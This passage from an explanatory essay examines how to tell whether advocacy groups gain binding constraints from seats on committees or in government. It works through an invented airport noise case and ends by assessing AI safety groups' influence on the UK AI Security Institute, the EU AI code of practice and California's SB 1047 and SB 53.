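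Cress and Snow compared the outcomes against six conditions: whether the organisation was viable, used disruptive tactics, had sympathetic allies, had the city's support, clearly explained what was wrong, and clearly explained what to do about it. They found that viability and the two clear explanations were especially important. Whether disruption helped depended on the political situation the organisation faced.

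This does not show whether representation led to relief. Cress and Snow treated representation as a result to explain and did not test it as a possible cause of the other three results. Even if the same organisations won both, their strengths could explain the overlap, since a well-run organisation with a clear plan for a shelter is a good candidate for both a task force and a shelter. Six yes-or-no conditions already give sixty-four possible combinations, and fifteen organisations can fill at most fifteen of them. Adding representation as a seventh condition would double the number of combinations.

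### When an authority has a reason to respond

A seat may help a group more when its demand fits something the authority already needs. John Dryzek and colleagues make this argument in *Green States and Social Movements* (2003), a comparison of environmental movements in Norway, the United States, Germany and Britain from about 1970. They chose countries whose governments treated movements differently. Norway funded environmental groups and appointed them to committees. The United States was open to groups that could organise themselves. Germany's established system of interest groups mostly left environmentalists out, and Britain under Margaret Thatcher actively excluded many groups.

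Access to government did not put Norway's activists clearly ahead of Germany's. Dryzek and colleagues found that inclusion in Norway produced some moderate gains but left few independent activists to push for more. Exclusion in Germany brought fewer gains at first, but activists who could not get into government formed protest networks, research institutes and eventually a green party, and their ideas later influenced policy. Exclusion therefore had some long-term benefits, though it must have frustrated activists with immediate goals, such as stopping a particular power station.

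Dryzek and colleagues explain the differences through what they call state imperatives, the things any government must do to survive, such as keeping order, maintaining economic growth and keeping its citizens' consent. A movement gains from inclusion when it can tie its main aim to one of these imperatives. President Richard Nixon faced large protests against the Vietnam War and a restless younger generation. Environmental reform was a way to win back some consent, and his administration created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. When environmentalists' aims conflicted with economic growth, however, access was more likely to bring them symbolic rewards.

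At the airport, the residents' seat might be valuable if the authority needed local consent to get permission for a new terminal. It would probably be much less valuable if the authority mainly wanted to keep the cargo contract.

One weakness of the argument is that a government's needs are easier to identify after it has acted. If Nixon had ignored the environmentalists, a historian could say that consent was not at stake. To use the idea for prediction, a researcher would have to list a government's needs before seeing its decisions. The comparison also includes only one country of each type, so anything else peculiar to Norway or Germany could explain part of the result.

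Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, offer more systematic evidence on whether insiders help. They reanalysed yearly data from 1975 to 1995 on ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements in Italy, Switzerland and the United States. They based their measure of allies on friendly parties' seats in parliament. They checked policy two years later for ecology and peace and five years later for nuclear power, so the conditions at least came before the result.

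They conclude that movements influence policy mainly when protest coincides with powerful allies, favourable public opinion or both. In their ecology cases, for example, policy changed after three of the four periods of high protest and none of the five periods of low protest. In Switzerland between 1991 and 1993, the ecology movement had the highest score for allies of the study's thirty periods, but there was little protest and policy did not change.

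The pattern does not hold for the peace movements, where policy changed after only one of six periods of high protest but after five of seven periods of low protest. Giugni and Yamasaki expected peace movements to have the hardest task, because they challenge governments on core interests and foreign policy. An ally in parliament also differs from a seat for the movement, since the ally can vote. The ecology cases do give Piven and Cloward some support, as allies in parliament did not seem to make up for a lack of protest.

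### How access can hurt the group that has it

The main danger discussed so far is that access might weaken the group. Judd uses a mathematical model of lawmaking to show that access can also hurt a group that stays as strong and skilful as before, because it changes what other people expect. Judd presents no data to support the model, but it identifies an effect that the studies above would miss.

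In the model, a group has access to one politician, its contact. The other three participants are a moderate, whose approval any proposal needs, and two partisans on opposite sides. In each round, one of the four is chosen at random to make a proposal. If the contact is chosen, the group can lobby with probability α, Judd's measure of access, by offering the contact something of value for changing the proposal. If the moderate rejects a proposal, the existing policy stays in force for that round and bargaining continues.

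The moderate accepts any proposal that is at least as good for her as waiting. If she expects later proposals to be worse, she will accept a wider range of proposals now, so both partisans can propose something closer to what they want.

Suppose an airport board already enforces one quiet hour a night and is considering more. The moderate member wants five. The residents want six and a half, and their contact on the board wants five and a half. Of the two partisan members, one wants no quiet hours and the other wants ten. In any round, each partisan has a 30 per cent chance of making the proposal, and the moderate and the contact each have a 20 per cent chance.

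Judd measures each person's dissatisfaction by the square of the distance between a policy and that person's ideal. Measuring policies as distances from the moderate's ideal of five hours, the furthest proposal she will accept is *x* hours away, where

*x*² = [(1 − δ)*q*² + δ*p*(α*y*² + (1 − α)*z*²)] / [1 − δ*r*]

Here *q*, the distance of the existing policy, is 4. The contact's chance of proposing, *p*, is 0.2, and the partisans' combined chance, *r*, is 0.6. The contact's proposal is *z* = 0.5 hours away without lobbying and *y* = 1 hour away with it, because lobbying moves the proposal to six hours, halfway between the contact's ideal and the residents'. Patience, δ, is 0.9, which means that everyone is fairly patient.

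Without access (α = 0), *x* is about 1.89, so the moderate will accept anything from roughly 3 hours 7 minutes to 6 hours 53 minutes. If the residents can always lobby their contact (α = 1), *x* rises to about 1.97, and the range becomes roughly 3 hours 2 minutes to 6 hours 58 minutes. The range widens because the moderate now expects the contact to propose six hours instead of five and a half, which makes waiting less attractive to her.

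The residents gain when their contact makes the proposal. After subtracting what they pay for it and allowing for the 20 per cent chance that their contact proposes, that gain is worth 0.10 on Judd's scale. But both partisans' proposals have moved further from six and a half hours, which leaves the residents about 0.18 worse off. They would therefore be better off without the access, even if it were free. They cannot fix this by promising not to lobby, because the moderate knows they would lobby when the chance came.

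The result reverses if the contact is somewhat more extreme than the group. Suppose the contact wanted seven hours and the residents still wanted six and a half. Lobbying would then pull the contact's proposal towards the moderate. The moderate would become more willing to wait and would reject more of the partisans' proposals. Judd finds that moderate groups want access to politicians somewhat more extreme than themselves and avoid access to slightly more centrist ones. If lobbying would not change the contact's proposal, access has no effect in the model.

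The model fits some seats much better than others because it requires a contact who can make proposals, a group with something to offer, and other decision-makers who know about the access and adjust to it. A noise committee whose papers the board ignores meets none of these conditions. The model also covers ordinary interest groups as well as challengers, and many challengers have no money or expertise to trade. It is more relevant to a group with a good relationship with one board member than to a group that sits on an advisory committee.

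### Timing, selection and cause

Accepted groups could win gains more often than other groups even if acceptance had no effect, because strong groups may be more likely to win both. Suppose there are fifty strong groups, each with an 80 per cent chance of winning acceptance and, independently, an 80 per cent chance of winning gains. There are also fifty weak groups, for which both chances are 20 per cent. On average, fifty groups will win acceptance, forty of them strong and ten weak. Thirty-four of those fifty (68 per cent) will win gains, compared with sixteen of the fifty groups without acceptance (32 per cent).

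The gap in Gamson's data is somewhat larger. Among groups that did not seek displacement, 83 per cent of those accepted and 43 per cent of the others won new advantages. A slightly bigger difference between strong and weak groups could easily produce that gap, so the comparison would look much the same whether or not acceptance had an effect.

Groups also choose when to use their access. Bos, in *Working Papers*, describes a model in which an interest group writes a proposal for a friendly legislator when it expects weak opposition and stays out when it expects strong opposition. The group's proposals are therefore likely to pass, while those that start with the legislator are likely to fail. Pass rates alone would make the group look more persuasive than it was, because its success came partly from choosing proposals that faced weak opposition. An authority can create the same false impression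 by inviting a group to help write a rule that the authority had already decided to adopt.

Dates can help rule out some explanations. If night flights fell in April and the residents joined the committee in June, the seat did not cause the fall, although the authority may have conceded to get them to join. If the seat came first, it could have caused the fall, but the authority might also have offered it because a new director was already planning to cut flights. A useful record would include what the authority was planning before the offer, what the group did with its access and whether it kept up its pressure.

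On the evidence so far, some kinds of acceptance probably help, especially union recognition, which gives workers a right to bargain and leaves them able to strike. There is much less reason to think an advisory seat helps by itself. Access seems more useful when a group can still protest and when the authority needs something from the group.

Awarding seats by lottery would be a better test, but Judd points out that when one group gains access, other politicians may change their behaviour, which affects the groups that lost the draw. A lottery between two residents' groups at a single airport could therefore compare a group with a seat to a group whose prospects that seat had already changed. It would be better to draw lots among many airports, give residents a seat at half of them, and count night flights at all of them for several years.

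## How can one test whether a seat has produced a binding constraint?

Few authorities will award committee seats by lottery, so an evaluator usually has only one group, one seat and one set of rules to study. The rules may bind nobody, and even if they do, the group may have had little influence on them. Research on treaties offers ways to tell whether a rule binds, and research on lobbying and programme evaluation offers ways to tell who brought it about. A test that combines these methods is unpublished and has no track record, so its results are judgments that others can reasonably dispute.

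A binding constraint is a duty that an actor cannot drop on its own, that someone else can check and enforce, and that changes what the actor would otherwise do. An airport director's promise to avoid night landings "where practicable" is not binding, because the director can drop it at any time, nobody outside the airport can check it, and the planes will probably land as before.

### When a rule binds

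Treaties range from strict duties to statements of hope. To tell them apart, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, grade rules on three dimensions. Obligation means the rule legally binds the actor. Precision means it clearly defines what the actor must or must not do. Delegation means third parties, such as courts or inspectors, have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each is a matter of degree, and a rule can be high on one and low on the others.

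Drafters can weaken an obligation with a single verb. Members of the International Monetary Fund, for example, need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. An airport standard with the same verb would do little to constrain a cargo airline.

Vague wording does less harm when an outside body interprets it. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have spent more than a century working out what that covers. Without a court or regulator, an airport told to make "reasonable efforts" would decide for itself what was reasonable. A precise rule can also be weak. Abbott and colleagues point out that drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour might slow down for a sign saying "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55.

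"The Concept of Legalization" places technical standards among the arrangements with high precision but low obligation and delegation. A group on a standards committee can therefore spend two years refining a document that nobody has to follow. The document can become binding later if a law or contract incorporates it. For instance, the World Bank's policies on environmental assessment become binding when they are included in a loan agreement.

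The three dimensions deliberately leave out how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it, because Abbott and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to study whether legal form improves compliance. An evaluator judging a seat needs that information too, and can get much of it from four practical questions:

- **Who can withdraw the rule?** The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests lets a country leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The country itself judges whether they have. The European Convention on Human Rights also has emergency exceptions, but a court supervises their use.
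- **Who can inspect?** An airport that counts its own night landings can miscount them. An inspector with the radar logs is harder to fool.
- **What does a breach cost?** The cost has to exceed what the actor gains by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices.
- **Has anyone had to comply against their wishes?** Fines, cancelled flights and lost court cases are good evidence. A clean record is ambiguous, since it may mean that everyone obeyed or that nobody looked.

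### Why a perfect record can mislead

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law argued that countries mostly keep their treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted that this showed enforcement mattered little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier music.

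Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that they agreed to do roughly what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe what they would have done, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the countries signed, or from the trend in the years before. They admit that both estimates are crude.

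Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the parties gain more by cheating on them. In one calculation, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if each side answers cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to an airport that agrees to ban landings between two and three in the morning when it already has no landings at that hour. It will comply perfectly, but the residents will sleep no better. The ban could still bind the airport later if night freight became more profitable, so an evaluator should record the rule's depth now and check it again after conditions change.

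### Three ways to measure influence

Attribution means showing that a gain would have been absent, weaker or later without the group. Lobbying researchers face much the same task, and Dür (2008) compares three approaches to it in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*.

Process tracing follows the steps between a group's actions and a decision, using documents, press reports and interviews. It lets a researcher examine rival explanations closely, but it can miss influence exerted in private. Interviews fill some of the gaps, although lobbyists tend to claim credit and officials tend to deny that anyone swayed them. Researchers also disagree about how much influence is enough to count. An oil companies' forum opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills, which the European Union did not set up. A case study nevertheless judged the forum not particularly influential, because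 it had affected only technical questions. Dür objects that a group that gets what it wants should count as highly influential.

Researchers who study attributed influence ask participants or experts to say who had influence. The method is relatively simple and can cover private meetings as well as public campaigns, but it measures reputation for influence. In European trade policy, for example, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaign groups.

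Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each side wanted. Vannoni's *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* describes a recent convergence on this approach. The method can detect influence that left no trace, but it can also credit a group that was merely lucky. Measuring how close the outcome is to each side's position can also mislead. If the residents want seven quiet hours, the airline wants none and the regulator grants three, the result is closer to the airline's position, even though the residents may have moved the regulator from zero to three.

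Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so he recommends combining methods. He admits that the methods may give different answers, with no obvious way to reconcile them. For a single seat, it makes sense to compare the outcome with the group's demands first, to see whether there is anything to explain, and then trace how the outcome came about. Participants' opinions are most useful for finding relevant documents.

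### What a document can prove

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence about a decision into four kinds of test, according to what it can prove. A group might, for example, claim that it got independent inspections into a noise standard.

| Test | Example of evidence | If the evaluator finds it | If it is absent from complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The chair spoke when the committee discussed inspections | The claim is slightly stronger | The claim is slightly weaker |
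| Hoop | The group proposed inspections before they appeared in a draft | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | A drafting officer's email says to use the group's paragraph | The claim is much stronger | The claim is somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | A full log of edits names the source of the clause as the group | The claim stands and its rivals fail | The claim fails |

Collier warns against taking these categories rigidly, and the evaluation resource BetterEvaluation notes that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. Even a full log of edits would show only who supplied the words, and someone else might have supplied similar ones a month later.

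Dated records of a group's demands guard against people later misremembering those demands to fit the outcome. Comparing successive drafts of a decision narrows down when a change was made, and therefore who could have caused it. But dates cannot rule out a cause that affected both the group and the decision. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* (Suh, 2012) describes a study by Soule and colleagues of the United States between 1956 and 1979. The study tested the usual view that women's movements increased legislators' support for women's issues, and found the relationship spurious. More women were taking paid jobs, which both helped the movements and improved women's status.

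Rival explanations can be true at the same time, as Collier stresses in a 2019 addendum to his article. A doctors' association might have asked for inspections too, and the committee might have needed to hear from both groups before it acted. Evidence that the doctors mattered would then not weaken the claim that the residents did too.

### A seat on a standards committee

In an invented case, the national aviation regulator has refused for years to limit night landings. The residents' group from the airport example redirects its campaign at the regulator, which becomes its antagonist. The regulator sets up a twelve-member committee to write a night-noise standard, and its staff circulate a first draft on 10 January. On 20 January the group leaves a signed list of its demands with a solicitor. On 1 February its chair takes a seat on the committee.

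| | Group's demands, 20 January | First draft, 10 January | Second draft, 1 June | Final rule, 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet hours** | Seven, from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. | None; airports "should endeavour" to limit noise | Three, from 1 to 4 a.m. | Three, from 1 to 4 a.m. |
| **Who counts landings** | Outside inspectors | Each airport | The regulator's inspectors, from radar logs | The regulator's inspectors, from radar logs |
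| **Fine per landing** | $20,000 | None | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| **Who can drop the rule** | Parliament | Each airport | The regulator, at any time | The regulator, after a public hearing |

The committee approves the final text by nine votes to three, with the chair in the majority.

Under Gamson's typology, the regulator has accepted the group. The group won three of its seven quiet hours, an outcome that a strict coder will record as co-optation and a generous one as a full response. Neither code covers inspectors or fines.

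Coding by policy stage gives more detail. The regulator put night noise on its agenda before the chair joined, so that step cannot be credited to the seat, though it might be credited to earlier protests. The content changed a great deal between the first two drafts. The rule would have passed by eight to four without the chair's vote. Implementation depends on what the inspectors do.

The evidence that the rule binds is fairly good. An airport cannot opt out, and the regulator cannot repeal the rule without a hearing at which residents may object. If a night landing is worth $8,000 to the airport and inspectors catch nine in ten, the expected fine is 0.9 × $12,000, or $10,800, so the airport would lose money by breaking the rule. If airports still counted their own landings and reported one breach in ten, the expected fine would be $1,200, and breaking the rule would be very profitable.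 The rule therefore deters night landings mostly because of the inspections. In the first year the regulator issues fourteen fines, mostly for delayed flights, and the airport pays them.

The rule's depth is modest. Before it took effect, five planes landed between one and four on an average night, and the number had been falling by one a year. Afterwards almost none did, but the airline moved two of the flights to half past four. Residents therefore hear three fewer landings a night than before the rule, and two fewer than if the earlier decline had continued.

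### How far one piece of evidence should move a judge

The inspections matter most, so an evaluator might start by asking who got them into the rule. Befani (2020, *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*) advises testing a narrow claim instead of a broad one such as "the group influenced the regulator". Here the claim could be that the committee adopted inspections because of a paragraph the chair submitted to a drafting meeting on 3 March. The rival explanations are that the doctors' association on the committee persuaded it, or that the regulator's lawyers would have insisted on inspections anyway. Before reading the drafts, the evaluator writes down a 30 per cent chance that the claim is true.

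The June draft turns out to repeat forty words of the chair's paragraph. The evaluator now needs two more estimates, the chance of finding such a match if the claim is true and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. In an illustration of her own about one organisation influencing another's strategy, Befani puts these at 50 and 5 per cent. Bayes' rule combines them with the starting estimate, or prior:

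P(claim | match) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.81

The same sum is easier to follow as counts across a thousand hypothetical committees like this one. The paragraph caused the inspections in 300 of them, and 150 of those show matching text. It did not cause them in the other 700, but 35 of those also show matching text. So the paragraph caused the inspections in 150 of the 185 committees with matching text, or 81 per cent.

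That is a large change for one document to produce, and it depends heavily on the 5 per cent. Suppose the chair had copied her paragraph from a published Danish standard that every member had on the table. Someone else could easily have copied it too, so the chance of a match even if her claim were false might be 40 per cent. The estimate would then rise only from 30 to 35 per cent. Under the original 5 per cent assumption, if complete drafts showed no matching text, the estimate would fall only to 18 per cent, because a committee can take an idea without taking the words.

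The conclusion also depends on the prior. With the original figures, a sceptic who started at 10 per cent should end at 53 per cent, and an admirer who started at 60 should end at 94. Evaluators who are unsure of their estimates can use ranges. If the chance of an accidental match is between 5 and 15 per cent, an evaluator who started at 30 per cent should end between 59 and 81. Publishing these numbers lets a critic say which one is wrong.

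Weak evidence can add up, but only if the pieces are independent. Suppose each of ten committee members says the group was responsible, and each had a 60 per cent chance of saying so if it were true and a 40 per cent chance if it were not. Ten independent statements would raise a prior of 50 per cent to 98 per cent. If all ten members are repeating what the chair told them, their statements count as one, and the estimate should rise only to 60 per cent.

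Befani also warns about confirmation bias, or favouring evidence for what one already believes. An evaluator working for the residents may spend a week reading their emails and an hour reading the doctors', and then find that only the residents left evidence. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) presents a version of the method designed to reduce this bias and illustrates it with an evaluation of a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

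IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* explains that the method can show how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. A probability of 81 per cent therefore does not mean that the group deserves 81 per cent of the credit. To find the net effect, the evaluator has to return to the landings and estimate how many there would have been without inspections.

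The seat's effect also needs to be separated from the group's, because the chair could have sent the regulator the same paragraph during a public consultation. The seat probably mattered if the committee settled the clause in a closed meeting and ignored letters from outside. If the committee copied just as freely from people without seats, the group may deserve nearly all the credit, rather than the seat.

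### Blocked proposals and closed meetings

A group can do its best work by preventing a change to a rule. If the airline asks the committee to delete the inspections and the chair persuades the committee to keep them, the drafts before and after will be identical, and someone comparing them would see no influence.

Meyer (2003), in *Social Movements and Public Policy*, gives a much larger example. Richard Nixon admitted in his 1978 memoirs that antiwar protesters had constrained his options in Vietnam, ruling out nuclear weapons or an effective threat to use them. Protesters who saw the war continue could hardly have known this. The admission is useful evidence but far from conclusive, since a former president may have been glad to blame protesters for how the war went.

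To judge a blocked proposal, an evaluator has to know what would have happened without a decision. Researchers call this the reversion point, and *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of lobbying success differ depending on whether they account for it. Suppose an existing rule gives residents three quiet hours, the airline wants none, and the committee settles on two. The residents have lost an hour if the old rule would have stayed in force during a deadlock, but they have gained two if it was about to expire.

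Any group with no results to show can say that things would have been worse without it. The claim is credible when a dated document contains the worse proposal, its backers had a realistic chance of getting it adopted, and the group acted before those backers gave up. An opening bid that an airline never expected to win does not meet that standard.

Confidentiality also makes influence hard to test. If committee members may not discuss their meetings, a group will leave few public traces whether or not it has real influence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a public trace if the group's claim of influence is true and a 2 per cent chance if it is false. Finding no trace should then lower a 30 per cent estimate that the claim is true only to about 28 per cent. Silence is therefore weak evidence against the claim, and a group's statement that "we did a lot that we cannot talk about"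 should leave the estimate roughly where it started.

A group can reduce the problem by negotiating the terms of secrecy before it joins. It could ask to deposit dated copies of its proposals with an archive that will open them after five years, or ask for an independent reader who can see the drafts and confirm or deny a specific claim. If the authority refuses both, the group should expect outsiders to discount what it later says about its influence.

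### Gains that come late or do not last

Some vague agreements become strict ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding, but Abbott and colleagues describe most of its commitments as general or even hortatory. The Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. An evaluator who judged the result in 1986 would have found almost no constraint. But an evaluator who waits longer, or extends Gamson's fifteen-year window, also counts more gains that the group did nothing to cause. One compromise is to judge a seat at several fixed dates, perhaps after two, five and ten years, and credit it with a later rule only if documents connect that rule to the group's earlier work.

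Other gains are temporary. According to Giugni's summary of Piven and Cloward's argument about welfare, governments usually withdraw their concessions once the turmoil subsides. A repealed rule may still have bound people while it was in force, so an evaluator should multiply its effect per year by the number of years it lasted. If the noise standard prevents two landings a night and the regulator repeals it after two years, it prevents 1,460 landings in total. A weaker rule that prevents one landing a night for ten years prevents 3,650.

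The repeal procedure also helps show how binding a rule was. A rule was harder to drop if the regulator had to hold a hearing, publish its reasons and defend them in court than if a director could cancel it by memo. If a rule survives only while residents are blocking the road, its force comes mainly from the blockade.

### What to write down before the first meeting

Most of these judgments are much easier if the group keeps a record from the start. On the day it accepts a seat, it could write down:

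- its demands in order of importance, with the smallest result it would count as a gain;
- the current rule, the latest draft and a count of what is happening now, such as landings per night;
- what it expects to happen without its involvement, with a probability;
- who else is asking for the same things;
- what the seat allows, including votes, access to drafts, freedom to speak and any payment;
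- what it has agreed to give up, such as blockades or lawsuits;
- the dates on which it will judge the seat, and the results that would make it leave.

In their record, the residents might list inspections as their first demand and three quiet hours as the least they would accept. They might note that there are five landings a night between one and four, that this number is falling by one a year, and that the doctors' association is an ally. They might also write that the chair will resign after eighteen months if the draft still lets airports count their own landings.

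Publishing all of this would weaken the group's bargaining position, because an airline that knows the residents will settle for three hours has no reason to offer four. The group can publish its main demands and leave the rest with someone it does not control, who releases the whole record on an agreed date. Someone outside the group should also check the demands at the start, because a group that expects others to judge it may, like the school orchestra, choose demands that were about to be met anyway, in this case by the regulator.

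The forecast is probably the most useful entry and the one a group will least want to make. If the residents write in January that the regulator has a 40 per cent chance of adopting inspections without them, they cannot claim in December that inspections were unthinkable before they had a seat.

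## What have AI safety groups gained from seats in government and lawmaking?

AI safety groups are campaigners and researchers who want to stop the most capable AI systems (frontier models) from doing large-scale harm. They act on behalf of more or less everybody. They want to change how a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, behave, but many of their seats are in governments, which still have to make the companies act. An evaluator has no forecast made in advance to compare with the groups' results, and must work from bills, drafts, press releases and court papers.

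### Testing by invitation in Britain

Britain brought safety researchers into government early. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards what he called God-like AI. Two months later ministers made him chair of a taskforce on frontier models. They turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, around the Bletchley Park summit that November. Its senior staff have included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

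These researchers wanted governments to test models before the public could use them. Leading companies agreed to this at the summit, but the agreement was and still is voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). They called the institute's work invaluable but added that it is not a regulator and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

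The arrangement therefore fails most of the practical tests for a binding rule. A company decides whether inspectors can examine its models, and it can withdraw access at any time. Refusing might embarrass the company, but it would not lead to a fine. The MPs point out that cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. It also leaves open what happens if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

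The institute has still done some good. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. If the companies then fixed them, the public benefited, although no law required the fixes. The case for crediting the institute is fairly strong because its own staff ran the tests, but it is unclear how many of the same flaws the companies' testers would have found a few weeks later.

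Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. A select committee of MPs wants the government to fill ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of any power to halt their deployment, but ministers can decline because the committee can only make recommendations.

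On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Most challengers never get that kind of hearing. But even if Burnham agreed with the whole letter, he would need Parliament to pass a law before he could force a company to hand over a model.

### The European code and the Act behind it

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, before the European Commission recruited outside experts to draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many kinds of task. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the governance researcher Marta Ziosi. About a thousand companies, academics and civil society organisations could comment on their drafts.

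Safety experts did better than civil rights groups. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that companies should assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies need only consider. Civil society groups protested, and Reporters Without Borders left the process over its treatment of risks to reliable information.

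The final code, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over those. They must let independent evaluators test their riskiest models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

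The experts wrote the text, so its wording is good evidence of their influence, but companies were lobbying at the same time and the Commission had its own views. The experts may also have blocked attempts to remove loss of control, which was in both the first and last drafts.

The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI (2025) announced that it intended to sign, then cited the code in a letter to California's governor to argue that the state should avoid duplicating or contradicting European requirements.

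A company that refuses to sign the code of practice still has to obey the AI Act. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must also test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, but a company that doesn't sign must show this another way.

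The experts therefore deserve credit for much of the detail but not for the underlying duties, which legislators had adopted before the drafting began. Some safety groups deserve part of the credit for those duties because they had lobbied for years to get general-purpose models into the Act. But they did this from outside government, and the later seats cannot have caused it.

Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In early December 2026 the enforcement powers had been in force for only four months, so even perfect compliance would not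 yet mean much.

*The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include software that screens job applicants, which had been due to come under the rules in August 2026. The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Campaigners against discrimination, who had already lost ground in the code, now have to wait at least sixteen months longer than planned for the part of the Act that matters most to them.

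### California's veto and what came after it

In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and finding votes for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, carried it through the legislature. He weakened it on the way, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

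Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also announced that he would consult a group of experts, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. They published their report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener.

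| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main target** | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Safety plan** | Write one, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year | Publish one and follow it |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| **Shutdown** | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
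| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Largest fines** | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| **Who sues** | The attorney general | The attorney general |

SB 53 is binding in one important respect. Since the start of 2026, it has required large developers to follow their own published safety plans, which companies could previously ignore. But each developer writes its own plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. A developer can therefore comply by promising only what it was going to do anyway.

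The fine is small too. Suppose a company could earn an extra $30 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model a month early. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the attorney general were certain to find out. If the model had used $1 billion of computation, the largest first fine under SB 1047 would have been $100 million, enough to deter the company if the chance of paying it were above 30 per cent. But that fine would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. A European fine of 3 per cent on a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, so a 5 per cent chance of paying it would offset the $30 million gain.

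Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions in California's law after the technology industry lobbied them. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed which workers the law protects when they report a danger. The final version mainly covers employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, so an engineer in another department who finds a problem could be left unprotected.

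### Who should get credit for SB 53?

The most direct written evidence favours the governor's experts. SB 53 began in January 2025 as a short bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced new disclosure duties that it said drew on the experts' recommendations. In Collier's terms this is close to a smoking gun, although Wiener had a motive to emphasise the connection because he needed the signature of the governor who had appointed the experts.

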